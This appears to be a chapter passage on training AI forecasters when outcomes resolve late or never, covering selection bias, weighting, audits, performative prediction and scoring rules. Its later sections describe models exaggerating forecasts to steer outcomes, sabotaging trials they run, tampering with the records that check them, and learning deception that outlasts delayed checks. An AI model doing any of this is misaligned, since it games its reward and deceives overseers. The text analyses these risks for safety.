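Every step so far needs an outcome, but many claims never get one or get it too late to use. FutureWorld discards the 35.65% of its questions that have no answer on schedule. Answers can be missing because sources publish late or because organisers postpone or cancel events. Han and colleagues acknowledge that discarding these questions wastes rewards, because some answers could appear on later days. For the benchmark they run alongside the training, they wait an extra day so that more questions resolve.

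Claims that resolve usually differ from claims that don't, so training only on resolved claims introduces selection bias. A city's highest temperature appears in a database every evening, while the outcome of a negotiation may stay unclear for weeks. A trainer who discards unresolved claims gives the model more practice at weather than at diplomacy, and then measures its skill on the same unbalanced set. If the missing claims were instead a random third, the only loss would be money, because the trainer could start with about half again as many questions and end up with the same number of rewards.

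### How claims drop out

The claim about the drug trial might never resolve, or might resolve too late, for several reasons. The model might have claimed only that the drug would "show promise", which no resolver can mark true or false. The company might run out of money before it enrols a patient. It might finish the trial, dislike the result and publish nothing. The result might arrive in 2031, long after the trainer has replaced the model. Or the model might give the drug a 10% chance of success, and the company might decide not to run the trial because of that forecast.

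The harm from a missing result depends on how closely the reason it is missing is related to the outcome. If a company never finishes a drug trial because another product bankrupted it, losing the result does little harm, because the bankruptcy has little to do with whether the drug works. Missing results do more harm when companies stay silent about failures. Suppose companies run 100 similar trials, of which 50 succeed and 50 fail, and announce every success but only half of the failures (invented numbers). The trainer sees 75 results, 50 of them successes, so the model learns to predict a 67% chance of success instead of 50%. Adding more trials reported the same way would make the model more confident in its estimate without correcting it.

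The rule written for the drug trial avoids this by counting the claim as false if no results are reported by the deadline, which keeps hidden failures in the training set. A default answer is less suitable for cancellations. A trial cancelled before it enrolled any patients hasn't failed, and marking its claim false would teach the model that drugs from companies short of money don't work.

### Claims that come true early

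A claim of the form "X will happen by this date" can come true on any day before the deadline, but a resolver can usually mark it false only at the deadline. The claims resolved before then therefore include too many true ones.

In an invented example, a trainer records 500 claims with a one-year deadline and 500 with a three-year deadline. In each group 30% will come true, and the events are spread evenly over the period. After a year, all the one-year claims have settled, 150 as yes and 350 as no. Of the three-year claims, 50 have come true and 450 are still open. That makes 200 yeses among 550 settled claims, or 36%. The bias gets worse before it disappears:

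| Time since recording | Settled yes | Settled no | Share yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 200 | 350 | 36% |
| Two years | 250 | 350 | 42% |
| Just before the three-year deadline | 300 | 350 | 46% |
| Three-year deadline | 300 | 700 | 30% |

These averages understate the problem, because the model is given each claim's deadline. Any three-year claim that settles before the third year ends must have settled as a yes, so a model that trains on claims as they settle will learn to answer close to 100% whenever the deadline is far away. The question about a Sudanese civil war before 2036, which Paleka and colleagues found in a replay dataset, has the same fault. Live training can produce it without any leak, because the trainer updates the model as soon as each claim settles.

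Marking the open claims as false causes the opposite error. After a year, only 50 of the 500 three-year claims have come true, so the model would learn to predict 10% instead of 30%.

Online advertisers have worked on this problem for more than a decade. They want to predict whether someone who clicks on an ad will later buy something, which they call a conversion. *Display advertising* (2017) puts the delay at a few milliseconds to months. Advertisers can record a conversion when the purchase happens, but no event ever confirms that a click won't lead to one. Yang, Zhan and Li (2020) describe how systems that learn from a live stream of clicks have to choose between waiting for accurate labels and training on fresh data.

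The simplest remedy is to score each cohort, meaning all claims with the same recording date and deadline, only at its deadline. The trainer holds back the reward for an early yes until then. In the example, only the 500 one-year claims would enter training after the first year, and 30% of them would be yeses, which is the correct rate. The 50 early yeses among the three-year claims would wait another two years. This removes the bias, but the trainer doesn't use what it already knows about the first year of the longer claims.

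Splitting the horizon into shorter periods puts that knowledge to use. The model states the chance that the event happens in the first year, then the chance that it happens in the second year if it hasn't happened before, and likewise for the third. After one year, all 500 three-year claims have an answer to the first of these questions, with 50 yeses and 450 noes, so the right forecast was 10%. The right forecasts for the later years are 50 in 450, or 11.1%, and 50 in 400, or 12.5%. The chance that the event never happens is

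0.9 × 0.889 × 0.875 = 0.70,

which gives the original 30% for the whole period. The trainer can score each answer with an ordinary proper scoring rule when its year ends, and the yeses and noes arrive together.

This works well for events that could happen at any time, such as a resignation or an earthquake, but it helps little with the drug trial. The company will almost certainly report nothing in 2027, so a model can forecast that year nearly perfectly without learning anything about the drug.

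Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) adds a second model that predicts how long a conversion takes. If more time has passed since a click than the predicted delay, the click counts as a no. If it is too early to tell, the click is in effect left out of training. The reasoning can be written as a formula. Let *p* be the chance that a claim comes true by its deadline, and *F* the share of true claims that have already come true. An open claim will then still come true with probability

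*p*(1 − *F*) / (1 − *pF*).

For the three-year claims, *p* is 0.3 and *F* is one third after a year, so the probability that an open claim will eventually resolve yes is 0.2/0.9, or 22%. After two years it is 12.5%. A trainer could use 22% as a provisional outcome for each of the 450 claims still open after a year. Added to the 50 early yeses, these give a total of 150, the correct number.

The formula needs *p*, which the model is supposed to learn, so the trainer has to estimate the chance and the delay together. The estimate of *F* also has to come from older claims. If events now take longer than they used to, the trainer will count too many open claims as noes. Chapelle's conversions take up to a month, so an advertiser can soon check the predicted delays against what happened, but a trainer with three-year claims may have only one or two completed cohorts to learn from.

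### Weighting by the chance of resolution

Waiting doesn't help with claims that will never resolve on their own. But if the trainer can estimate each claim's chance of resolving, *c*, the resolved claims can represent the missing ones, with each resolved claim counted 1/*c* times. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting. If half the claims of some kind resolve, each one that does counts twice, once for itself and once for a missing claim like it.

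Suppose a trainer has 1,000 claims (all numbers invented). Of these, 800 are straightforward, resolve with a chance of 0.9, and have an average Brier score of 0.15. The other 200 are awkward, resolve with a chance of 0.1, and have an average score of 0.30. The trainer can expect 720 straightforward claims and 20 awkward ones to resolve. Their plain average is

(720 × 0.15 + 20 × 0.30) / 740 = 0.154,

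although the true average over all 1,000 claims is 0.18. The model looks better than it is because the claims it handles badly have mostly vanished. With weighting, the 720 claims count 1.11 times each and represent 800, the 20 count ten times each and represent 200, and the average comes out at 0.18. In training, the trainer would multiply the advantages of each claim's rollouts by the same weights.

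The weighting makes the average noisier, because 20 claims now carry a fifth of the weight. If one 80% forecast among them turned out wrong instead of right, its Brier penalty would rise from 0.04 to 0.64 and the weighted average would rise by 0.006. Four such changes would shift the average by almost as much as the whole correction. A standard measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here, the 740 resolved claims are worth only about 346 equally weighted ones. Capping the weights reduces the noise but brings back some of the bias. With a cap of five, the average would be 0.167.

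*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that predicting which cases get an outcome is an ordinary learning problem, because the data show whether each past case got one. A trainer could use the subject, horizon and source of old claims to estimate the chance that a new one will resolve.

Weighting also requires that, among claims that look alike beforehand, those that resolve are no different from those that don't. Companies that hide their failures violate this condition. In the example of the 100 trials, all the trials looked alike beforehand and 75% produced a report, so every reported result gets the same weight and the success rate stays at 67%.

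Medical researchers face the same problem when they measure the accuracy of a test, and call it verification bias. Doctors recommend biopsies mainly for patients whose scans look abnormal, so researchers mostly find out only whether those patients have the disease. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of these have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of these have cancer.

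If researchers count only the patients with biopsies, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers (91%) and correctly clears 35 of 60 healthy patients (58%). Scaling the biopsy results up to all 100 abnormal scans and 400 normal ones gives an estimated 67 cancers in the first group and 50 in the second. With this correction, the scan detects only 57% of cancers but correctly clears 91% of healthy patients, the reverse of the pattern in the uncorrected results.

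The corrected figure depends heavily on the five patients who had cancer but a normal scan. With two such patients, the detection rate would have been 77%, and with one, 87%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a study of 5,000 people in which researchers checked the true condition of 10%. The corrected results were about right on average, but they varied as much as those of a fully checked study of about 100 people. Checking 60% of the people was no better when almost all of them came from the 60% with the highest test results, because the study then found hardly any cases the test had missed. Similarly, a trainer with too few resolved claims about diplomacy gains nothing from adding thousands about the weather.

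### Paying to settle a random sample

The trainer can also audit a random sample of unresolved claims by paying someone to settle them, perhaps by searching court records, asking the company for its data or running an experiment. Because the trainer sets the chance of an audit, that chance is known exactly and cannot depend on the outcome.

If the trainer audits a random fraction *q* of claims, they multiply each audited reward by 1/*q* and give the rest a reward of zero. The average stays correct, because a reward *r* contributes *r*/*q* with probability *q*. But its variance rises from

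E[*r*²] − (E[*r*])² to E[*r*²]/*q* − (E[*r*])²,

where E means the average over many claims.

A model that forecasts 80% on every claim and is right four times out of five gets a Brier reward of −0.04 when it is right and −0.64 when it is wrong. The average reward is −0.16, with a variance of 0.058. If the trainer audits a random tenth of the claims, multiplies their rewards by ten and counts the rest as zero, the average stays the same but the variance rises 14-fold, to 0.81. To estimate the average reward as precisely as before, the trainer needs 14 times as many claims and must pay for 1.4 times as many answers.

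Subtracting the average before multiplying removes that extra variance. The variance is then 0.58, ten times the original, so auditing 100 of 1,000 claims is as informative as having 100 claims that all get checked. GRPO gets most of this benefit because it subtracts the group average and an unaudited claim has no effect on the update. The optional division by the group's standard deviation would cancel the multiplier, which is another reason to omit that division.

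If every claim has the same chance of an audit, the multiplier only changes the size of the updates, and the trainer could train on the audited claims without it. The multiplier matters when some claims resolve on their own and others need an audit. In the example with 1,000 claims, 740 resolve on their own and 260 don't. Suppose the trainer audits a random 65 of the 260 and counts each four times, while the 740 count once. The largest weight falls from ten to four, and the effective sample size rises from 346 to about 560. The trainer also no longer has to assume that the 20 awkward claims that resolved resemble the 180 that didn't.

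Audits can also lose some of the cases they select. Gravitt, Paul and colleagues (2010), in *Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing in a Cervical Cancer Screening Program*, compared three screening tests on 2,331 women in India. They called back women with a positive result for a closer examination, and also examined a random 20% of all participants whatever their results. Weighting the outcomes to represent everyone raised each test's estimated specificity, the share of healthy women it correctly cleared, by about ten percentage points. But of the 114 randomly chosen women who needed a biopsy, 61 refused. Gravitt and colleagues had to assume that these women were as likely to be ill as women with the same test results who agreed. A trainer who picks 65 claims at random and then gives up on the 30 hardest has to make a similar assumption.

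The largest exercise of this kind is SCORE, a US-funded programme described in the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). It tested, among other things, whether people and machines can predict which social science findings will hold up in a new study. The programme drew claims from 3,900 papers, far more than researchers could retest. Two groups of human forecasters made predictions that were right 76% and 78% of the time for the claims that researchers did retest.

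Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, report how that sample shrank. The team randomly chose 1,500 papers as eligible, started work on 198 and finished 164. The findings of 49.3% of the finished papers held up by the usual test, a statistically significant result in the same direction. Which studies went ahead depended on cost, time and the interests of available researchers. Psychology's share grew from 24% of the original papers to 35% of the finished ones, while political science fell from 14% to 9%.

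Weighting each field by its share of the 3,900 papers moves the success rate only from 49.3% to about 49.8%, so the change in the mix of fields hardly matters. Cost may matter more, because expensive studies were less likely to be repeated and weighting by field cannot correct for that. Tyner and colleagues say one could plausibly argue that the findings of expensive studies are more reliable, less reliable or neither.

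In a smaller SCORE project, described in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, researchers chose which claims to test. They covered 35 of 100 claims, and six of their studies were too small to use. Some claims stay unresolved even when there is money to check them. Another SCORE team set out to rerun original analyses, but data were available for only 24% of 600 papers.

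The audit should settle claims by the same standard as the outcomes that arrive without it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive X-ray test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on seeing no sign of a clot later. Using a better check for positive results than for negative ones makes a test look more accurate than it is. A trainer would make a similar mistake by settling high forecasts from official filings and low ones by a quick search, since a search that finds nothing tends to confirm a low forecast.

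### Claims that nobody tests

Weighting and audits both fail for claims that have no chance of resolving, because 1/0 is not a usable weight. This happens when people act on a forecast in a way that prevents the outcome. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) study bail decisions in *The Selective Labels Problem*. The court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. The outcomes available for training therefore depend on the decisions that the predictions are meant to improve.

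D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from lending. If a human officer approved a loan that a model would refuse, the repayment record shows who was right, but if the officer refused a loan that the model would approve, there is no repayment record. Without further assumptions, a researcher can only calculate the outcomes if all of those borrowers had repaid and if none had.

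The same calculation for drugs gives a wide range of possible scores. Suppose a company has 100 candidate drugs, and a model gives 50 of them a 60% chance of success and the other 50 a 10% chance (invented numbers). The company tests only the first 50, and 60% succeed. On those drugs the model looks perfectly calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.24. Its score over all 100 would be 0.125 if every untested drug would have failed, and 0.525 if every one would have worked, which is far worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. The true success rate in the untested half could be 30%, three times the forecast, and the company would not find out because it never tests those drugs.

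Differences between decision-makers can partly make up for missing outcomes. Lakkaraju and colleagues use these differences in a method called contraction. Suppose that courts assign defendants to judges at random, and that one judge releases 90 out of 100 while a stricter one releases 80. The researcher has the model pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to detain, then compares the outcomes of the remaining 80 with those of the 80 the stricter judge released. These outcomes are all on record because both groups were actually released. A trainer could do something similar if two companies read the same forecasts but one was willing to test less promising drugs. The method can't show what would have happened with the ten defendants whom even the lenient judge detained, or with drugs that both companies rejected.

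When a claim never resolves because people followed the advice, someone has to act against the advice to check it. A company could test a few rejected drugs chosen at random, which gives every drug some chance of an observed outcome and makes weighting possible again. A handful of tests would be too few to estimate the success rate reliably. If the true rate among the 50 rejected drugs is 30%, testing five of them produces at least one success 83% of the time, but this still happens 41% of the time if the true rate is 10%. Random tests make sense when they are cheap, as with advertisements or small software experiments. A company will rarely pay for a clinical trial that it expects to fail, and asking patients to join one is hard to justify.

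For some groups, the law prevents the outcome from being observed. For example, De-Arteaga and colleagues note that defendants arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release before trial. For such groups, they propose using experts' judgement in place of the missing outcome, provided that the experts almost always agree. They tried this on 83,311 reports to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where staff decide which reports to investigate. The data show whether a child was later placed outside the home only for the reports that staff investigated. De-Arteaga and colleagues recorded no placement for cases where the estimated chance of an investigation was below 5%.

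On the real data this made little difference to measured accuracy. De-Arteaga and colleagues also built a partly artificial version in which the staff were always right when they confidently dismissed a case. A model trained only on observed outcomes from this version did badly on the dismissed cases, and testing it on observed outcomes didn't reveal the problem. But the artificial version assumes that confident experts are right, and they leave cases where experts share a misconception to future work. In delayed verification this remedy would reward the model for agreeing with people, which is what waiting for outcomes was meant to avoid. If the company's scientists rejected a drug because of a mistaken theory of the disease, the trainer would record their mistake as the outcome and reward the model for repeating it.

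## Removing the incentive to shape outcomes

A forecast can stop a company from running a trial or change the result of a trial that goes ahead. If a model's published forecast gives the drug trial a low probability of success, investors may withdraw and the company may run out of money. The claim that the trial would succeed then resolves as false, and the model gets a good score even if its forecast wasn't based on any evidence about the drug.

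A model's score can improve in three ways without the model knowing more. Its forecast can change the outcome, as it does when investors react. Its other actions can also change the outcome. For example, a model that also ran the trial's recruitment could enrol patients so slowly that the company missed the deadline. Finally, the model or someone else can alter the record used to check the claim, for instance by pressuring whoever writes the press release. Proper scoring rules don't prevent any of this, since they reward honesty only when the forecaster can't change the chance of the event and the record is accurate.

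### Forecasts that move the event

A performative prediction changes the probability of what it predicts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, write the event's true chance as a function *f* of the published forecast *p*. A forecast is a fixed point if *f*(*p*) = *p*, meaning it is still correct after people react to it. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty because readers can rely on such forecasts when making decisions. At least one fixed point exists if *f* is continuous, and exactly one exists if any change in the forecast moves the chance by at most a fixed fraction of that change.

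Suppose that a high forecast helps the drug company raise money, and that the true chance of success is

*f*(*p*) = 0.49 + 0.3*p*

(an invented formula). The fixed point is 70%, since 0.49 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.7. But a forecaster that maximises its Brier score won't report 70%. Its average penalty is still the squared error plus a term for the event's unpredictability, and now the report affects both:

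(*p* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*) = 0.4*p*² − 0.68*p* + 0.49.

This is lowest at *p* = 0.85.

| Published forecast | Chance of success afterwards | Squared error | Unpredictability | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 85% | 74.5% | 0.011 | 0.190 | 0.201 |
| 100% | 79% | 0.044 | 0.166 | 0.210 |

The exaggerated forecast is wrong by 10.5 points, but it makes success more likely and therefore easier to predict. A small exaggeration, such as raising the forecast from 70% to 71%, adds only 0.00005 to the squared error and reduces the outcome's unpredictability by 0.0012.

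Setting the slope of the average penalty to zero gives a general rule for the best report, as long as it lies strictly between 0 and 1:

*p* − *f*(*p*) = *f*′(*p*) × (*p* − ½).

Here *f*′ is the forecast's influence, or how many points the chance moves for each point the forecast moves. The left side is the error, which is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or is exactly 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version of this for proper scoring rules in general: if *f* varies smoothly and at random, the best report is almost never a fixed point unless it is 0% or 100%.

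A forecast can't be more than 50 percentage points from 50%, so by the same equation the error is at most half the influence, or 15 points in the example. Oesterheld and colleagues also bound the forecast's distance from the fixed point, and in the example that bound is about 21 points.

Influence can push a forecast in either direction. If the fixed point were 30% and the influence were still 0.3, the best report would be 15%, and the drug would then have a 25.5% chance. If the fixed point were 80%, the best report would be 100%.

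Some forecasts make themselves less likely to come true. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) gives the example of an election forecast so confident that the favourite's supporters stay at home. In his model, the more extreme the forecast, the more the candidate's chance moves towards 50%. If a candidate starts with an 80% chance, a forecast of about 73% makes itself accurate, because the chance then becomes about 73%. But the forecaster gets the best Brier score by reporting 68%, after which the chance is 76%. So a forecaster who wants the best score exaggerates forecasts that help to fulfil themselves and tones down those that don't.

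Even a forecaster restricted to honest reports may prefer some outcomes to others. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers base their decision to withdraw money partly on the forecast, and in the example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points. Honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an average Brier penalty of 0.09, compared with 0.24 for 60%. The score therefore gives the AI no reason to choose 10%, which would probably save the bank, over 90%.

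These examples assume that forecasts strongly influence outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes and found an average distance of 0.10 between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities. This shows that sizeable errors are common when influence is common. The simulations can't show how much real forecasts influence events, and forecasts may have almost no influence on many drug trials.

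### Choosing a different scoring rule

With two outcomes, a trainer can make the error as small as they like by changing the scoring rule. Let *G*(*p*) be the average score of an honest forecaster when the chance is *p*. Under the Brier score it is −*p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest at 50%. For any smooth proper scoring rule, the error of the best report is

*f*′(*p*) × *G*′(*p*) / *G*″(*p*),

so the trainer needs a rule whose slope *G*′ is small compared with its curvature *G*″. If the slope is *e*^(*Kp*), the ratio is 1/*K* everywhere. For the drug trial, *K* = 30 would keep the error to one percentage point.

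But this rule makes accuracy matter far more for some probabilities than for others. With *K* = 30, a small misreport near 67% lowers the expected score about 150 times as much as the same misreport near 50%. A model trained with this rule could easily become inaccurate on events with probabilities near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a tight limit on the error has such a disparity, and that the disparity grows exponentially as the limit tightens.

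With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the worst-case error arbitrarily small if the trainer knows only a limit on the forecast's influence. This applies, for example, when the trainer asks for the probabilities that a trial succeeds, that it fails, and that the company stops it early. For small influences, the smallest worst-case error any rule can achieve grows at least in proportion to the influence. Better scoring is therefore only a partial remedy, and trainers also have to look at how the forecast affects events.

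### Which training methods reward influence

The results above describe an ideal forecaster that knows *f* and picks the best report. A model in training doesn't start out knowing *f*, and what it learns depends on how the trainer produces and uses the scores. The comparison in this table is an inference from how the methods work, and no experiment has confirmed it.

| Training method | Can a report change its own outcome? | What the training favours |
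|---|---|---|
| Replay | No, the event is over | Honest forecasts |
| Live claims, unpublished forecasts | No, if nobody acts on them | Honest forecasts |
| Live claims, published forecasts, rewards compared across claims | Yes | Influence, to the extent that reports move outcomes |
| Live claims, published forecasts, rewards compared within one claim | Yes, but the compared forecasts share the outcome | Mostly honest forecasts, if influence is moderate |
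| Repeated fitting to observed outcomes | Yes, but each update treats the outcome as fixed | Fixed points |

GRPO belongs to a family of algorithms called policy gradients, which reinforce high-scoring outputs whatever the reason for the score. Suppose a model makes one forecast for each of many claims like the one about the drug trial, and the trainer publishes every forecast. Half say 70% and half say 85%. The average penalty is 0.210 for the 70% forecasts and 0.201 for the 85% forecasts, so training gradually favours 85%. The model doesn't have to understand investors or intend to influence them for this to happen.

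This pressure is weak. It would take about 6,000 claims with each forecast for the gap of 0.009 to reach 1.96 standard errors. But the pressure is always in the same direction, so it can add up over a long training run even if a test of a few hundred claims would not detect it.

GRPO's usual comparison within a group removes much of the pressure to shape outcomes. Suppose a group contains forecasts of 70% and 85%, and the trainer publishes the second, which makes the chance of success 74.5%. Both forecasts are scored against the same trial, with an average penalty of 0.192 for the 70% forecast and 0.201 for the 85% one. Publishing the higher number made the trial easier to predict for both, but subtracting the group average cancels that shared gain, so the forecast closer to the resulting chance scores better. If the trainer publishes the 70% forecast instead, that forecast still has the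 lower average penalty, at 0.210 compared with 0.2325.

The protection can fail if each extra point of forecast moves the chance of the event by more than half a point. The outcome would then end up closer to a published exaggeration than to an honest forecast, so the exaggeration could score better in its own group. The protection also disappears if the trainer has only one forecast per claim and compares its score with scores on other claims.

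In repeated fitting, the trainer publishes forecasts, observes how often such events happen, and trains the model to predict that frequency next time. In the drug example, published forecasts of 85% lead to success 74.5% of the time, so the next forecasts are 74.5%. Later forecasts are 71.4%, then 70.4%, and continue towards 70%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that procedures of this kind reach fixed points under suitable conditions. When there are several fixed points, the starting forecast determines which one training reaches, regardless of their scores. In the bank example, forecasts that start at 50% move to 47.6% and eventually to 10%, while forecasts that start at 70% move to 71.8% and eventually to 90%.

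Even if training never directly rewards a model for exploiting its influence, the model could start to do so in use. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways this could happen. The model might search through possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score. It might also learn from historical data to pursue high scores, and then apply that aim once it can affect events. Hudson doesn't estimate how likely these are, but the second applies directly to replay.

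Developers can also reintroduce the incentive when they choose between finished models. If they train ten models on replayed events, publish the forecasts of all ten, and keep the one with the best record, they may be selecting the model whose forecasts influenced events most.

### Keeping forecasts sealed

The simplest remedy is to keep each forecast secret until the claim resolves, so that investors can't react to it. The trainer must also keep it from company staff, other models, and anyone who might trade on it. But nobody can use a forecast while it is secret. A company deciding in 2026 whether to fund a trial gains little from a forecast that becomes public in 2028.

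A compromise is to seal only some forecasts and reward only those. In a counterfactual oracle, a random draw decides whether anyone will read the forecast. If nobody reads it, the trainer waits for the outcome and gives the reward. If people read it, they can act on it, but it earns no reward, so the predictor never earns a reward by influencing readers. Oesterheld and colleagues mention earlier work on predictors that forecast a counterfactual world they can't influence, and cite a 2017 paper by Armstrong and O'Rorke among the early work on the problem.

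If the trainer seals a random tenth of the forecasts, collecting 5,000 rewards takes 50,000 forecasts. The model also learns to predict what would happen if nobody read its forecast. If the drug would have a 60% chance in that case (another invented number), the model would learn to forecast 60%. When the company publishes this forecast, the formula gives a chance of 67%, so the forecast is seven points too low for the people who read it.

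For some purposes, it is better to ask what would happen if nobody read the forecast. An epidemic forecast of this kind is a useful warning, even if people act on the warning and make the forecast wrong. It doesn't suit an investor who wants to know what will actually happen, because its error grows with its influence.

### Audits

Chan suggests penalising forecasters whom an audit finds to have misreported. In his model, the probability of failing an audit rises with the distance between the forecast and the true probability. For the drug trial, suppose the expected penalty is *K* times the squared distance from 70%. Added to the Brier score, it makes the best report

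0.7 + 0.06 / (*K* + 0.4).

Without audits, the best report is 85%. It falls to 75% with *K* = 0.8 and to 71% with *K* = 5.6, but never reaches 70%. Chan proves that in his models no penalty, however large, makes the honest report the best one under a strictly proper scoring rule, unless the true probability is 0%, 50% or 100%.

He therefore proposes dropping the scoring rule. The forecaster gets a flat reward whatever happens, minus the audit penalty. The forecaster can now affect only the penalty, so the best report is exactly honest. For a human expert, this would be like a fixed salary with a fine for misreporting.

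Chan's penalty works only if the auditor can recognise a misreport. He acknowledges that the penalty implicitly uses the true probability, and that a wrong forecast may look as plausible as the right one. A trainer who knew the true chance that the drug would succeed wouldn't need to wait for the trial. If the auditor only judges whether 85% sounds reasonable, that brings back the problem of persuasion that delayed verification was supposed to avoid. Chan also doubts whether anyone can penalise an algorithm. That seems less serious during training, where the trainer can subtract the penalty from the reward.

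Audits may still catch cruder cases. If a model arrives at 70% in its stored reasoning but publishes a forecast of 85%, an auditor can see that something is wrong without knowing the true probability.

### Conditional forecasts

The trainer can also ask for forecasts that already take people's reactions into account. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with a case in which no single forecast can be right. If a forecaster puts the chance of many Covid-19 cases above 50%, officials impose social distancing and there are few cases. If the forecaster puts the chance lower, officials do nothing and there are many. The forecaster can solve this by predicting many cases without distancing and few with it, since both predictions are correct whatever the officials decide.

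For the drug trial, a model could give the chance of success if investors fund the trial in full and the chance if they don't. Boeken and colleagues show that this works when the conditions in the forecast capture every route by which the forecast affects the outcome, and no hidden factor affects both the conditions and the outcome. Private information among investors would break the second requirement. Investors who fund a trial despite a low forecast probably know something good about the drug, so funded trials would do better after low forecasts than after high ones. The chance of success given full funding would then still depend on the forecast.

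Even when both requirements hold, ordinary scoring rules can reward dishonesty, because only the forecast for the chosen option is scored. Hudson takes an example from Othman and Sandholm that fits a company choosing between two trial designs. Design A has a 50% chance of success and design B has 25%. If the model reports both honestly, the company picks A, and the model's average log score is −0.69. If the model says 20% for A, the company picks B, and the score improves to −0.56, since an event with a 25% chance is easier to predict than a coin flip. This halves the company's chance of success, but the model still looks well calibrated because its forecast for B was accurate and its false forecast for A is never tested.

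Random tests, like those of the rejected drugs, would expose such forecasts. But Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking sufficiently bad options, and that taking them with only a very small probability requires very large amounts of training data.

Boeken and colleagues propose two other solutions. One applies when the forecast informs a decision, and aligns the forecaster's score with the interests of whoever decides. It requires the trainer to specify those interests, which may be difficult. The other scores the forecaster on an unbiased estimate of the gap between its forecast and the chance that results, so that making the event more predictable earns nothing. For a yes-or-no event, two independent outcomes *y*₁ and *y*₂ that follow the same forecast are enough to compute such an estimate, since

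(*p* − *y*₁)(*p* − *y*₂)

averages out at the squared error (*p* − *f*)², without the term for unpredictability. In the drug example, its average is lowest at exactly 70%. But the trial will happen only once. The trainer would need a second, independent trial with the same chance of success, which is realistic for advertisements and rarely for drugs.

### Competing forecasters

Hudson proposes making two or more forecasters compete. Each forecaster's reward is its score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards add up to zero. A forecaster that steers the company towards a more predictable option improves its rivals' scores as well as its own, so its reward does not rise.

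In the example with two designs, suppose one model says 20% for design A and the other honestly says 50%. The company trusts the most favourable forecast for each option, which Hudson calls an optimistic rule, so it picks A. The dishonest model's average log score is −0.92 and the honest one's is −0.69. After subtracting the other model's score from each, the dishonest model loses 0.22 and the honest one gains 0.22. If both models had said 20%, either could have gained 0.22 by switching to 50%. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the company gets its preferred option and an honest forecast for it, and that only zero-sum competition achieves this.

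Competition also helps with unconditional forecasts. Suppose the trainer publishes the average of two models' forecasts for the drug trial. If one model forecasts 70% and the other 85%, the average is 77.5% and the drug has a 72.25% chance. The model that forecast 85% then has a worse Brier score than the other by about 0.016. When both forecast 70%, neither gains by changing its forecast.

The method has practical drawbacks. The trainer has to run at least two capable forecasters, and Hudson's main proofs assume that they all have access to the true probabilities. Models built on the same data may share an error, and then neither gains by correcting the other unless one of them detects it. The optimistic rule requires the company to ignore the less favourable forecast, and Hudson admits that the company may find this rule hard to follow when the forecasters disagree. With two forecasters,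 the company can instead average their forecasts if its preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition.

Hudson tested the idea in a toy environment. Models trained to compete did not learn to manipulate, even where the environment rewarded it. Competition also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, faster and more completely than taking away the incentive did. These results are encouraging, but a toy environment provides little evidence about forecasters that know much more than the people reading their forecasts.

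### Models that also act

None of these remedies addresses a model that can influence the outcome in some other way. If a model makes a sealed forecast that a trial will fail and also runs the trial, it still has an incentive to slow recruitment. Competition might give it an incentive to do so secretly, because it would then have information that its rival lacked.

The natural response is to separate forecasters from actors. Hudson describes a proposal known as oracle AI, in which developers let highly capable systems make predictions but not pursue goals on their own. In delayed verification, the forecaster could read documents and state probabilities. Other systems or people would run the trial, and their rewards would not depend on the forecaster's score.

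This gives up some useful evidence, since a forecaster that can write to the trial's investigators or run a small experiment will probably forecast better than one that can only read. It also excludes tasks that combine forecasting with acting, such as ordering stock for the simulated wholesaler of Bansal and colleagues. In that task, the trainer can reward profit instead of forecasting accuracy, so that the model gains nothing by making demand low and predictable. But a model can also pursue profit in harmful ways.

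### Whether a longer wait is safer

A trainer might be able to deal with bad behaviour by waiting longer before giving the reward, since frauds tend to come to light. The best case for this is a thought experiment from the debate about AI alignment. An owner gives an AI $100,000 and promises to press a reward button if they can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account. After the withdrawal, they wait another year so that lawyers and accountants can look for law-breaking and the police or the public have time to complain. The owner doesn't need to understand the AI's business, only to hire competent people and refuse to press the button if any wrongdoing turns up.

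Delaying the reward filters out many fakes. In an invented example, 60 of 100 apparent successes are genuine, 30 are fakes discovered within a year, and 10 are fakes that last longer. If rewards were immediate, 40% would go to fakes. After a year's wait, fakes would receive 10 of the 70 remaining rewards, or about 14%.

But all ten of those are fakes that survived a year of checks. Training would favor deception that holds up over clumsy deception, so a larger share of the next generation of fakes would last. A longer wait also rewards longer-term planning. To earn the reward, the AI has to pursue its aim for years, anticipate the checks, and hide any wrongdoing until they end.

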